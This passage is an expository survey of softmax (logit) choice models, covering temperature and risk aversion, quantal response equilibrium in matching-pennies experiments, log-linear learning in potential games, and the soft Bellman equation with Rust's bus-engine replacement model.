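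A time limit is different from the time people choose to take. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2017) note that in earlier studies people took longer over lotteries of similar value, and that longer decisions went with more errors. A researcher who sorts choices by how long they took may therefore estimate a higher temperature for slow choices than for fast ones, even if each person would choose better with more time.

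### When more caution looks like more risk

The scale of utility causes a worse problem when the payoffs depend on something the analyst is trying to estimate. Economists often measure aversion to risk by assuming that an amount of money c has the utility

u(c) = c^(1−ω)/(1−ω),

or log c if ω = 1. Someone with ω = 0 cares only about the average amount, and a higher ω means more caution. The analyst calculates the expected utility of each gamble, puts these numbers into the softmax rule, and looks for the ω that best fits the choices.

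*Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015) uses a choice between $5 for sure and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise to show what can go wrong. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble and everyone else prefers the $5, so a higher ω should always make people less likely to choose the gamble. In the table, the third column applies the softmax rule to expected utilities at T = 1, and the last two columns apply it in other ways.

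| Risk aversion ω | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of gamble: noise in utility | Chance of gamble: noise in dollars | Chance of gamble: noise in ω |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.900 | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.594 |
| 0.5 | −1.123 | 0.245 | 0.100 | 0.350 |
| 0.75 | −1.268 | 0.220 | 0.044 | 0.246 |
| 1 | −1.200 | 0.231 | 0.029 | 0.165 |
| 2 | −0.702 | 0.331 | 0.020 | 0.026 |
| 5 | −0.225 | 0.444 | 0.018 | below 0.001 |

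With noise in utility, the chance of taking the gamble falls until ω is about 0.75 and then climbs back towards one half. The model therefore predicts that extremely cautious people gamble almost as often as they play safe. This happens because raising ω shrinks the differences in utility. The difference in utility between $5 and $1 is 4 units at ω = 0, 1.61 at ω = 1 and 0.25 at ω = 5. A temperature of 1 is small compared with 4 but large compared with 0.25, so a higher ω means noisier choices as well as more caution.

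An analyst who holds T at 1 then can't tell some cautious people from less cautious ones, because two values of ω give the same probability. Someone who takes the $5 every time gets an estimate of 0.75, since no other value makes the gamble rarer. The problem worsens with larger sums. If every sum is a hundred times as large, the reversal starts at about 0.34, and as the sums grow further, its starting point approaches 0.19, where the two options are equally good.

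#### Putting the noise somewhere else

As a remedy, Apesteguia and Ballester recommend the random parameter model, in which the noise affects ω and not the utilities. On each occasion the person has a slightly different attitude to risk and takes whichever option is better for her at that moment. If the noise follows the logistic distribution with scale 0.5, the chance of the gamble is 1/(1 + exp((ω − 0.19)/0.5)), as in the last column. This is again a softmax rule, but its temperature is in units of risk aversion.

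They refitted both models to lottery choices that 253 people had made in an earlier experiment. The estimated ω was 0.66 with noise in utility and 0.75 with noise in ω. Among the most cautious participants the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, a wider gap, as the theory predicted. The same reversal can occur when patience is estimated from choices between earlier and later sums, but there the two methods gave nearly identical estimates, 0.27 and 0.26. Apesteguia, Ballester and a co-author (2024) later modelled differences in risk and time preferences together.

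The random parameter model also has a weakness, because it predicts that people always choose an option that is better at every value of ω. A single choice of $4 when $5 was on offer would refute it, whereas the ordinary softmax rule allows for such mistakes.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept the criticism of noise in expected utilities but think that it is too demanding in general, because greater caution does not always mean a stronger preference for the safer option. Suppose one gamble is an even chance of $1 or $50, and a riskier one replaces the $50 with an even chance of $40 or $60. The two are equally good at ω = 0, while the safer one is worth about 14 cents more at ω = 0.5 and about 7 cents more at ω = 1. At ω = 5 the difference is almost zero, because someone that cautious considers almost only the worst outcome, which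 is $1 in both gambles. If noisy choice depends on how much people care, this person's choices should be close to even, and the problem is that this pair of gambles is a poor way to measure caution.

In the choice between the gamble and a sure $5, however, the strength of the preference does rise with ω. This can be seen by converting each option into the sure amount that is equally good, which for the gamble is $6.90 at ω = 0, $1.51 at ω = 1 and $1.03 at ω = 5. The fourth column of the table applies the softmax rule to these amounts with a temperature of $1, and the reversal disappears. Keffert and Schweizer show that this conversion is reliable when one of the options is a sure amount, but that it can fail for two risky options with the utility function used here. Their general method gives each option a penalty, the sum of money needed to make it as good as the best option, and adds the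 noise to these penalties.

A separate temperature for each person also hides much of the problem. When Keffert and Schweizer fitted a model with noise in utility and one amount of noise for everyone, the estimates of ω were compressed into a narrow range. When each person had her own amount, the estimates mostly agreed with those of the better models. But the fitted temperatures then adjust for differences in the scale of utility, which have nothing to do with carelessness. To get the probability of 0.018 in the bottom row of the table from utilities, T has to be about 0.057. Someone with ω = 0 and the same $1 of noise has T = 1. Comparing the two temperatures would wrongly suggest that the cautious person was 18 times as precise.

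### What else ends up in T

An estimated temperature reflects everything that affects choices but is missing from the payoffs. Suppose an analyst explains people's choices between two flights by the fares alone. The standard deviation is $24 for their preference between the airlines and $32 for their misjudgements. Together these give a standard deviation of $40, which corresponds to a temperature of about $22. If the analyst then asks people which airline they like and adds the answers to the payoffs, only the $32 is left, and the temperature drops to about $18 even though people are choosing no more carefully than before.

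Learning has a similar effect. If someone picks the better of two options 60% of the time in the first half of an experiment and 95% in the second, and the better one is worth one unit more, her estimated temperature falls from 2.47 to 0.34. An analyst who pools the two halves gets 0.81, which describes neither half. Ortega and Stocker tried to avoid this by training people first and assuming that their preferences stayed fixed during the test.

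Differences between people can make a group's estimated temperature rise with the stakes even though each person's temperature is constant. Suppose half of a group has T = 0.5 and the other half has T = 5. When the better of two options is worth one unit more, the group chooses it 71.5% of the time, which implies a temperature of 1.09. When it is worth three units more, the group chooses it 82.2% of the time, which implies a temperature of 1.96. The estimate rises because the low-temperature half almost always chooses the better option when the difference is three units, so nearly all the mistakes come from the high-temperature half.

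Assumptions about noise can also affect which theory of preference appears to be right. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a study by Buschena and Zilberman in which alternatives to expected utility fit the data better when the noise was assumed to be the same for every choice. When the model let the noise vary between choices, no alternative improved on expected utility for the same data.

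### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues start from the problem that, without some assumption about the noise, choices do not reveal which of two options a person prefers. This problem is more basic than the units of T. Suppose x looks better than y to a person by 1 unit on 60 of 100 occasions, and y looks better by 3 units on the other 40. She chooses x more often, but y is better by 0.6 units on average. The softmax rule excludes this case by assuming that the noise in the difference is symmetric.

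How long she takes to choose can reveal the lopsidedness. People decide faster when the options are further apart, a pattern found in judgements of which number is larger, choices between colours, and decisions about risk. In the example she would choose y quickly and x slowly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if she chooses x more often, and her choices of y are not too much faster, then x is the better option on average, whatever the shape of the noise. More exactly, x is at least as good as y if, for every length of time t, she chooses x within t in at least as many trials as she chooses y within t.

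A shorter time means a larger difference, so the condition means that, for any size d, x looks better by d or more at least as often as y does. The average difference, x minus y, is the sum over all d of the first frequency minus the second, so it can't be negative.

Response times can also show whether a pair of options is noisy or merely close. Suppose she picks z over x 60% of the time and z over y 80% of the time. Under a single temperature, x must be closer to z in value, and therefore better than y, but x might just be harder to compare with z. Response times can distinguish these cases if she chooses faster when the perceived difference is larger and the noise is symmetric, though not necessarily equal for the two pairs. Let m be z's average lead over x. By symmetry, z looks better by more than 2m exactly as often as x looks better than z, which is 40% of the time. These are the fastest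 two thirds of her choices of z (40% divided by 60%), so the time by which she has made two thirds of them corresponds to a difference of 2m. For y, the same reasoning uses the fastest quarter (20% divided by 80%). If the time is 0.9 seconds for x and 1.2 seconds for y, then z's lead over x is larger, so she prefers y to x and picked z less often over x because that comparison is noisier.

This assumes that difference and speed are linked in the same way for both pairs, which may not hold if one pair takes longer to read or is less familiar. *Who Likes It More* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times in a related way to compare groups' preferences in surveys and to measure biases in how people answer.

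Even choices and response times together do not determine the overall scale of the payoffs. Both would be unchanged if every payoff, all the noise, and the payoff difference needed to produce a given response speed were twice as large.

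## Softmax choice in games

In a game, a player's payoffs depend on what the other players do. If they choose at random, she has to go by expected payoffs, which depend on their probabilities, and theirs depend on hers. A logit equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities, one distribution for each player, in which everyone uses the softmax rule on her expected payoffs given the probabilities that the others actually use. Player i takes action a with probability

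p_i(a) ∝ exp(U_i(a)/T),

where U_i(a) is her payoff from a, averaged over the other players' choices. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the idea as the leading case of quantal response equilibrium, in which some other noisy rule can replace softmax. The standard solution in game theory, Nash equilibrium, has the same circular form, but its players put probability only on actions with the highest expected payoff.

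Every finite game has a logit equilibrium. Any list of choice probabilities for all the players determines the expected payoff of each action, and applying the softmax rule to these payoffs gives a new list. A logit equilibrium is a list that this process leaves unchanged. The new list depends continuously on the old one, and the set of possible lists is closed, bounded and convex, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists.

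### From even play to Nash equilibrium

At infinite temperature, every player chooses each of their actions with equal probability. If a sequence of logit equilibria converges as the temperature T falls to zero, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. The probability of any action that remains worse than the best one goes to zero, as it does for a single chooser, so players use only best responses in the limit.

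Some Nash equilibria are not limits of softmax equilibria as the temperature falls to zero. Suppose two players each get 1 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone. But A never has a lower expected payoff than B, so the softmax rule gives A a probability of at least one half at every temperature.

In other games, the logit equilibria can have several limits as T falls to 0. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. At T = 1 the only logit equilibrium has each of them choosing A with probability 0.804. Below T ≈ 0.32 there are three equilibria, and at T = 0.2 their probabilities of A are 0.007, 0.265 and almost 1. Only the last lies on the path that starts from equal probabilities at very high T and changes smoothly as T falls. McKelvey and Palfrey proved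 that in generic games, those without exceptional coincidences among the payoffs, this path leads to a single Nash equilibrium. That gives a rule for selecting one, but the proof doesn't imply that real players follow the path.

### Matching pennies with unequal prizes

The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Row wins X if the outcome is Up and Left, and 1 if it is Down and Right. Column wins 1 in the other two cases. Neither can settle on one action, since the other would exploit it, so in a Nash equilibrium each must randomise in a way that keeps the other indifferent. Row does this by playing Up half the time, and column by playing Left with probability 1/(X + 1). Raising row's prize X therefore changes only column's equilibrium behaviour.

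In a logit equilibrium, the row player does respond to her own prize. The table gives the probabilities of Up and Left at T = 0.5.

| Row's prize X | Nash: Up, Left | Logit: Up, Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.500, 0.200 | 0.719, 0.294 |
| 9 | 0.500, 0.100 | 0.861, 0.191 |

When X = 4 and column plays Left with probability 0.294, row's expected payoff is 1.176 from Up and 0.706 from Down. Dividing the gap of 0.47 by the temperature, 0.5, gives odds of e^0.94 for Up, or a probability of 0.719. If row plays Up with that probability, column's expected payoff is 0.438 higher from Right than from Left, so column plays Left with probability 0.294, as assumed. Finding these probabilities takes more care. If row responds to an even split, column responds to that, and so on, the probability of Up goes from 0.953 to 0.356 and never settles. A reliable method starts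 from even play at infinite temperature and follows the solution as the temperature falls.

The economist Jack Ochs ran this game in 1995 with X equal to 1, 4 and 9. Sixteen people played each version for about sixty rounds, keeping the same role and facing random opponents. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, report that row players chose Up more often when their prize X was higher. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, refitted the version with X = 4 and obtained the same temperatures and probabilities as McKelvey and Palfrey. The payoffs, in 1982 cents, are 1.114 and 0.279 for row's two prizes and 1.114 for column's.

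| Rounds | Observed: Up, Left | Logit fit: Up, Left | Temperature (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 0.616, 0.383 | 0.54 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 0.610, 0.405 | 0.64 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 0.614, 0.301 | 0.30 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | 0.500, 0.200 | near 0 |

The Nash prediction is 0.5 and 0.2 throughout. For the first 48 rounds the logit fit is much closer for the column players, and it gets the direction of row's departure right, although it overstates it early on. (One of Turocy's figures does not match the original. The log-likelihood for the first block is −2,796, against −1,747 in the 1995 paper, a discrepancy Turocy could not explain. It disappears if the block contained 1,280 pairs of choices, not the 2,048 that Turocy entered.)

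The estimated temperature of zero in the last row of the table is weak evidence that players had learned the Nash equilibrium. The row covers only four rounds, and row players chose Up less than half the time, which no logit equilibrium of this game allows. If Up were below one half, Left would be column's better action, so Left would be above one half. That would make Up row's better action, so Up would have to be above one half too. The closest the model can get to the data is the Nash equilibrium, so the estimated temperature is zero. Turocy also tried a quicker method, which calculates expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and then finds the T that best explains the choices. For the same four rounds it gives an infinite temperature, because both groups chose their better action less than half the time. Even when players were simulated to follow a logit equilibrium at T = 0.67,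 estimates from samples of 50 plays ranged from 0.19 to infinity.

### Quadrupling the stakes

If the temperature T is fixed, multiplying every payoff by four has the same effect as dividing T by four, so play should move towards the Nash equilibrium. McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber tested this in 2000 with matching pennies. Eight groups of twelve Caltech students each played two of four games, 50 rounds of each, with random partners. In game A, the row player's prizes were 90 and 10 cents and the column player's was 10. Game B raised column's prize to 40, and game C also quadrupled row's prizes, so that every payoff was four times as large as in A. Game D was game A with row's 90 cut to 40.

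The table compares the average frequencies from the session data in Goeree and colleagues with three predictions. The plain logit column uses T = 2 cents, which is about the best single value for the four games together. The last prediction adds risk aversion.

| Game | Nash: Up, Left | Logit, T = 2 cents | Logit with risk aversion | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.12 | 0.66, 0.27 | 0.64, 0.23 |
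| B | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.58, 0.25 | 0.63, 0.25 |
| C | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.55, 0.10 | 0.59, 0.23 | 0.59, 0.26 |
| D | 0.50, 0.20 | 0.63, 0.22 | 0.60, 0.35 | 0.55, 0.33 |

The own-payoff effect appeared again. Cutting the row player's large prize from 90 to 40 lowered the frequency of Up from 0.64 to 0.55, though only two groups played game D and their frequencies were 0.46 and 0.64. The stakes effect did not appear. From game A to game C, the frequency of Up should have fallen by 0.15 but fell by only 0.05, and the frequency of Left moved slightly away from its Nash value. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected the hypothesis that the temperature is the same in all four games.

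A single temperature does not fit both roles either. Given how column players actually played game A, row players' choices imply a temperature of about 22 cents, while column players' choices imply 2.3 cents. In game C the temperatures are about 166 and 6.9 cents. Temperature seems to have grown with the stakes, by a factor of about eight for row players and three for column players, whereas a factor of four would have left play unchanged. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tried to explain the result by differences between people.

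Goeree and colleagues propose risk aversion instead. They estimate that utility is roughly money to the power 0.57, so quadrupling a prize multiplies its utility by only 2.2, and 90 cents is worth only 3.5 times as much as 10 cents. With these utilities, column would need to play Left with probability 0.22 to keep row indifferent, even without noise, which is very close to the observed 0.23. So most of the apparent noise in the column players' choices may come from treating the row players' monetary prizes as their utilities.

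The estimate of risk aversion was almost the same in three sets of games, at 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43, where zero means indifference to risk. Lottery choices by people who had played one of those games gave 0.31. This is good support for the risk-aversion explanation, since nothing forced the numbers to agree. However, the 0.42 came from Ochs's experiment, which paid people in lottery tickets, a method that in theory should make risk aversion irrelevant. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the method did not work. The estimates might also reflect something other than risk aversion, such as a distorted view of probabilities. That fitted Ochs's data about as well, but the distortion was the opposite of the one psychologists usually find.

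### What quantal response can rule out

By the mid-2000s, researchers had fitted quantal response equilibrium to auctions, bargaining and many other experiments, often with impressive results. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how much a good fit proves. They showed that for any finite game and any set of positive choice probabilities, some distribution of noise that averages zero for every action makes those probabilities a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the noise terms must be independent but may have different distributions, or if they must share one distribution but may be correlated.

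Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give an example in which noise that averages zero makes a chooser usually take the worse option. Option 1 is worth 1 and option 2 is worth 2, and only option 1 has noise. The noise is +2 with probability 90% and −18 otherwise. When it is +2, option 1 appears to be worth 3, so the chooser takes the worse option 90% of the time. Changing the two noise values and their probabilities can produce any other percentage.

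The softmax form escapes the theorem because it fixes the noise distribution up to one parameter, so its predictions for a given game trace out a curve as T varies. This can still be a weak restriction. Haile and colleagues point to a game with three actions per player in McKelvey and Palfrey's paper. Below a certain temperature, logit equilibrium gives one action almost no probability and permits nearly any split between the other two, as long as the Nash action gets at least half. If people avoid the obviously bad action, the model will fit well almost whatever else they do. Researchers also tended to estimate a new temperature for each version of a game, which gives up the predictions that link one version to another. Haile and colleagues recommend holding the noise distribution fixed across games. Then, for example, if a player's actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rose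 after a change in payoffs, the total probability of the top few must not fall.

Goeree and colleagues answered this critique in 2005 by restricting the response function directly. A regular response function gives every action some probability, changes smoothly with payoffs, raises an action's probability when that action's own expected payoff rises, and gives better actions more probability than worse ones. The rigged noise above violates the last condition. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) goes further and calls the critique irrelevant, because practically every application assumes independent noise with the same distribution for every action.

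That assumption does make testable predictions, and one of them failed. In a 2002 experiment by Goeree and colleagues, each player chose between a safe action, paying 200 or 160 cents, and a risky one, paying 370 or 10. If players care only about average money, any standard noise distribution implies that the column player takes the risky action at least half the time. If she took it less often, the safe action would be worse for the row player, who would use it less than half the time. The risky action would then be better for column, so she would take it more than half the time, a contradiction. In the experiment, column players took the risky action 35% of the time, and the safe one was more common in all six sessions. No temperature can fit this result, and Goeree and colleagues again turned to risk aversion to explain it. The critique is still right that the general theory's testable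 content comes from the assumptions about noise, which need their own defence. For example, independent noise makes little sense when two actions are nearly the same.

### A theorem that leaves Nash and logit

In *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games*, Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2026) offer such a defence. They start from three properties of the predictions and do not model noise. First, an action with a strictly higher expected payoff than another is at least as likely to be played. The second property, bracketing, applies when someone plays two unrelated games at once, such as poker and rock-paper-scissors, and earns the sum of her winnings. If one set of probabilities is a valid prediction for the first game and another for the second, then playing the two games independently with those probabilities must be a valid prediction for the pair, though other predictions may be valid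 too. Third, the predictions do not depend on the players' names.

Any theory with these properties that makes at least one prediction for every game predicts either only Nash equilibria or only logit equilibria with the same temperature in every game. The key step in the proof uses a game in which only one player has a choice, between a prize of 1 and nothing.

If the theory predicts that she never turns the prize down, it can never predict an inferior action in any other game. Suppose it did, so that some player sometimes chose an action a that is worse than b by, say, 0.3. If she plays four copies of that game together with the test game, then by bracketing there is a valid prediction in which she sometimes plays a in all four copies and takes the prize, but never both plays b in all four and declines the prize. The second combination is worth 0.2 more, because she gains 1.2 across the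 four copies and loses a prize worth 1. The prediction therefore breaks the rule that better actions are never less likely.

If she instead sometimes turns the prize down, the earlier argument about unrelated decisions by a single chooser applies, so the log odds of taking a prize must be proportional to its size, with 1/T as the constant of proportionality. Probit equilibrium respects expected payoffs but fails bracketing.

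The theorem is a better justification than convenience for logit's special place among quantal responses. Luce's axiom is a weaker justification in games because giving one player an extra action can change how her opponent plays. This changes her expected payoffs and therefore the odds between her two original actions, even though she uses the softmax rule throughout.

The conclusion also requires one temperature across games, which McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber rejected. Sandomirskiy and colleagues acknowledge this, and also prove a version with a weaker first property, that an action is more likely than another if its whole distribution of payoffs is better. Players may then respond to something other than the average payoff, such as a mixture of the worst, best and average payoffs. This allows some attitudes to risk, but not the kind that Goeree and colleagues fitted. The permitted attitudes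 do not change when a player receives an extra sure payment, whereas modelling utility as a power of money implies that people become more willing to take risks as they get richer.

### Players who revise one at a time

Logit equilibrium does not describe how players reach it. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume studied players on a grid who play against their neighbours. At each step, one randomly chosen player draws a new action by the softmax rule, given the others' current actions. This process is called log-linear learning. In some games it leads to a Gibbs distribution over strategy profiles, where a profile is a list of everyone's actions.

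The games considered here are potential games, which have a single function Φ on action profiles, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever she alone changes her action. For example, suppose two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. If both hunt stag, each gets 4. A hare is worth 3 to whoever hunts it, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If Φ is set to 0 when their choices differ, it must be 1 when both hunt stag, since a hunter who switches to hare loses 1, and 3 when both hunt hare, since a hunter who switches to stag loses 3.

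To see why a Gibbs distribution results, take two profiles x and y that differ only in the action of player i. With n players, the chance of a step from x to y is

(1/n) · exp(u_i(y)/T)/Z_i,

where Z_i is the sum of the weights of i's actions given what the others are doing. The others do the same in x and y, so Z_i is the same for the step back. The ratio of the two chances is therefore exp((u_i(y) − u_i(x))/T), which equals exp((Φ(y) − Φ(x))/T). If the probability of each profile is proportional to exp(Φ/T), this is also the ratio of the probability of y to that of x. As many steps then go from x to y as from y to x, a condition called detailed balance, and the distribution stays as it is. Since the players can get from any profile to any other, it is the only distribution that does so, and play converges to it from any start.

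The potential plays the part of negative energy. For the hunters:

| Profile | Potential | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both hunt stag | 1 | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| Only the first hunts stag | 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Only the second hunts stag | 0 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| Both hunt hare | 3 | 0.810 | 0.977 |

At T = 1, moves from "both hare" to "only the first hunts stag" happen in 1.92% of steps, and moves back are equally common. As the temperature falls, nearly all the probability goes to the profile with the highest potential. Here that is "both hare", the safe outcome worth 3 each, although both hunters would do better hunting stag together. Their actions are also correlated, because each hunter reacts to what the other is doing. Each hunts stag 15% of the time, and they hunt it together 11% of the time, compared with 2% if they chose independently.

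Matching pennies has no potential. From any outcome, the loser gains by switching, then the other player gains by switching, and after four such moves they are back where they began. A potential would have to rise at every step yet end at its starting value, which is impossible.

### Several stable states in a crowd

Economists such as William Brock and Steven Durlauf have applied the same mathematics to social interactions, where people like to do what others do. Suppose everyone in a large population says yes or no to something, and the payoff is the share of people who make the same choice, plus 0.05 for yes. If m is the share saying yes minus the share saying no, each person says yes with probability

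1/(1 + exp(−(m + 0.05)/T)),

and this probability must match the share that m implies.

At T = 0.6 there is one solution, with 61% saying yes. Without the social term it would be 52%, so imitation amplifies a small private preference. At T = 0.25 there are three solutions, with 98%, 45% and 3% saying yes. The 3% solution exists even though everyone would slightly prefer yes if the crowd were evenly split. The 45% solution is unstable, since a small push in either direction grows. Physicists use the same equation for a magnet in which every atom interacts equally with every other, and in its two stable states the atoms point mostly up or mostly down.

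Log-linear learning settles into one distribution, which strongly favours yes at T = 0.25. This is consistent with the result above because the two describe different lengths of time. If a hundred people start out saying no, they can reach the state where most say yes only by passing through a split of about 45% yes. Profiles with that split are, taken together, tens of billions of times less likely than those in which three people say yes. A low temperature makes the distribution strongly favour one state, but it also makes the wait to reach that state from the other extremely long.

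### Joint play in twelve experiments

Logit equilibrium assumes that players randomise independently. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026) drop that assumption in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They start from correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. They allow gains from disobeying up to a limit, called slack, and select the joint distribution with the highest entropy among those that qualify.

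They fitted this model, logit equilibrium and Nash equilibrium to twelve two-action games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran with 108 groups of eight people over 200 rounds. The average KL divergence of the data from the predictions was 0.085 for Nash equilibrium, 0.0093 for logit equilibrium and 0.0040 for the correlated model. Logit equilibrium has a single parameter, and its average divergence is almost nine tenths lower than that of Nash equilibrium. In two of the games its divergence is only 0.0002.

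The correlated model's advantage is less impressive than it looks because the model has four parameters, a slack for each action of each player, to describe a joint distribution with only three free frequencies. With a single slack for all actions and players, which gives it as many parameters as logit equilibrium, its average was 0.0072. It did better than logit equilibrium in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. The correlation in the data also need not come from coordination, since averaging over groups that play differently produces it even if the players within each group choose independently.

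The logit model fit one-shot play between language models about 26 times worse than it fit human play, with an average divergence of 0.243. The correlated model did only slightly better, at 0.235. Zhao and colleagues chose a separate temperature for each game and pairing, so even the close fits to human play don't show whether one temperature would work for all twelve games.

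## Repeated decisions and changing temperatures

In the games of the previous section, each choice yields its payoff immediately. Many decisions also determine which options come next, as a chess move does. When the softmax rule is applied to such decisions, an action's payoff has to include the value of the choices it leads to.

### The soft Bellman equation

Write s for the chooser's current situation, or state. In state s, action a pays r(s, a) now and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a). A payoff that comes one step later counts for δ times as much, where the discount factor δ is usually below 1. If V(s′) is the value of being in state s′, action a is worth

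Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Suppose the chooser maximises her discounted payoffs plus, at every step, T times the entropy of her choice. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *ReLU and Softplus Neural Nets as Zero-Sum Turn-Based Games*, solve this problem by working backwards. The last step has no future, so it is the payoff-plus-entropy problem for a single choice. The solution is the softmax rule, and the value is the log-sum-exp. At the step before, nothing she does now changes the values of the later states, so the Q values are fixed numbers and she faces the same kind of problem again. In every state, then,

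p(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/T) and V(s) = T log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/T).

The second formula is the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation has the highest Q value in place of the log-sum-exp.

If there is no last step, V appears on both sides of the equation. The equation can be solved by starting from any guess for V and applying the formula repeatedly. If a guess is wrong by at most d in every state, the Q values are wrong by at most δd, and so is their log-sum-exp. Each round therefore multiplies the error bound by δ, and only one solution exists. Akbaş and colleagues prove a similar result for choosers who care about their long-run average payoff and do not discount. Under a condition on how the states mix, iterating the soft equation converges at the same guaranteed rate as iterating the ordinary one.

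### A room with more options

Suppose a chooser picks one of two rooms and then one option inside it, with no discounting. The first room has a single option worth 3. The second has four options worth 2.5 each, so its value is 2.5 + T log 4.

| Temperature | Value of first room | Value of second room | Chance of second room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3 | 2.639 | 0.026 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.193 | 0.595 |
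| 1 | 3 | 3.886 | 0.708 |
| 5 | 3 | 9.431 | 0.783 |

Above T = 0.36 the chooser favours the second room, although each option in it is worse than the one in the first. The probabilities are the same as if she had applied the softmax rule once to all five complete plans, so the problem with duplicates carries over. Even if the four options are the same thing in four colours, they raise the room's value by T log 4.

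At T = 1 she earns 2.65 on average, instead of the 3 she could have earned. Pitis shows that in any problem with a discount factor below 1, lowering the temperature never reduces the payoff she actually earns. For example, the best policy at T = 2 must have at least as much entropy as the best policy at T = 1, because each beats the other at its own temperature. If it also earned more, it would be better at T = 1 too. With n actions, she loses at most T log n/(1 − δ) compared with the policy that earns the most. For ten actions, T = 1 and δ = 0.95, this bound is 46, twenty times the bound for a single choice.

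### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The economist John Rust derived the same equation from Gumbel noise decades before it became common in reinforcement learning. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) models the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month he had to decide whether to replace the engine of each bus. Waiting raised the running costs and the risk of a breakdown, while a replacement cost about $8,000.

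If Zurcher minimised costs and saw only the mileage, he would replace every engine at the same mileage. In fact he replaced them at mileages ranging from under 90,000 to over 380,000. Rust objected to simply adding an error term to the predicted decision, because a theory of optimal behaviour would then describe someone who departs from it at random. Rust instead gave each option a payoff component that Zurcher saw and the analyst did not. A failed part could lower the payoff from keeping the engine, and a full workshop could lower the payoff from replacing it.

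Zurcher then takes the better option each month, knowing he will see new draws next month. If the draws are independent Gumbel noise, the average value of next month's better option is the log-sum-exp, and the soft Bellman equation follows. His choices look like softmax to anyone who does not see the draws. The model fixes T at 1, so costs are in units of the temperature. Rust used the known price of replacement engines to convert those units into dollars.

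The derivation assumes that, given the mileage, next month's noise is independent of this month's. Rust called this a strong assumption. For example, a workshop that is full in May is probably more likely than usual to be full in June.

Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the entropy term means different things in economics and reinforcement learning. In economics it is the average of the payoffs that people see and analysts do not. In reinforcement learning it is a direct reward for randomising, which keeps a program trying every action while it learns. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own choices. The programmer uses the entropy reward as a tool and can choose T to suit the learning.

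### When no finite value exists

The argument that a solution exists requires discount factors below 1. Pitis considers actions that make the future count for more, as an investment might, and gives an example with a single state. A safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5. A risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. Always playing safe has a value of 20, since 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. Taking the risky action once and playing safe afterwards has a value of −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, so the best policy never takes the risky action.

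The softmax rule takes it sometimes. Subtracting V from both sides of the soft Bellman equation shows that any solution must satisfy

exp((10 − 0.5V)/T) + exp((V − 25)/T) = 1.

The two terms are the probabilities of the safe and the risky action. As V rises, the first falls and the second grows, so their sum has a minimum, which is 3 × 2^(−2/3) × exp(−5/(3T)). A solution exists only if this minimum is at most 1, which requires an inverse temperature β of at least (1/5) log(27/4) ≈ 0.382, or a temperature T of at most 2.62.

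At this limit, the chooser takes the risky action one time in three. The average discount factor is then 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, so the future is no longer discounted. At any higher temperature, repeating the calculation gives ever larger values. At β = 0.6 there is a solution at about 20.2, close to the value of playing safe, but repeating the calculation leads to it only if the starting guess is below about 24.5.

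Pitis removes the problem by requiring that the weight of the future approach zero in the long run under every policy. The soft equation then has a unique solution at every temperature. This condition excludes the example, because always taking the risky action doubles the weight of the future at each step. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos can allow discount factors above 1 without this condition because their problems have a fixed last step, which keeps the values finite.

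### Log-sum-exp or the average payoff

If the randomness in the chooser's choices is error, she should value a future state by what she will actually earn there, which is the softmax-weighted average of the Q values. This average can change by more than any of the payoffs do. For payoffs of 3 and 0 at T = 1, raising the first by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.01 raises the average by 0.0118. Errors can therefore grow from one round of the calculation to the next.

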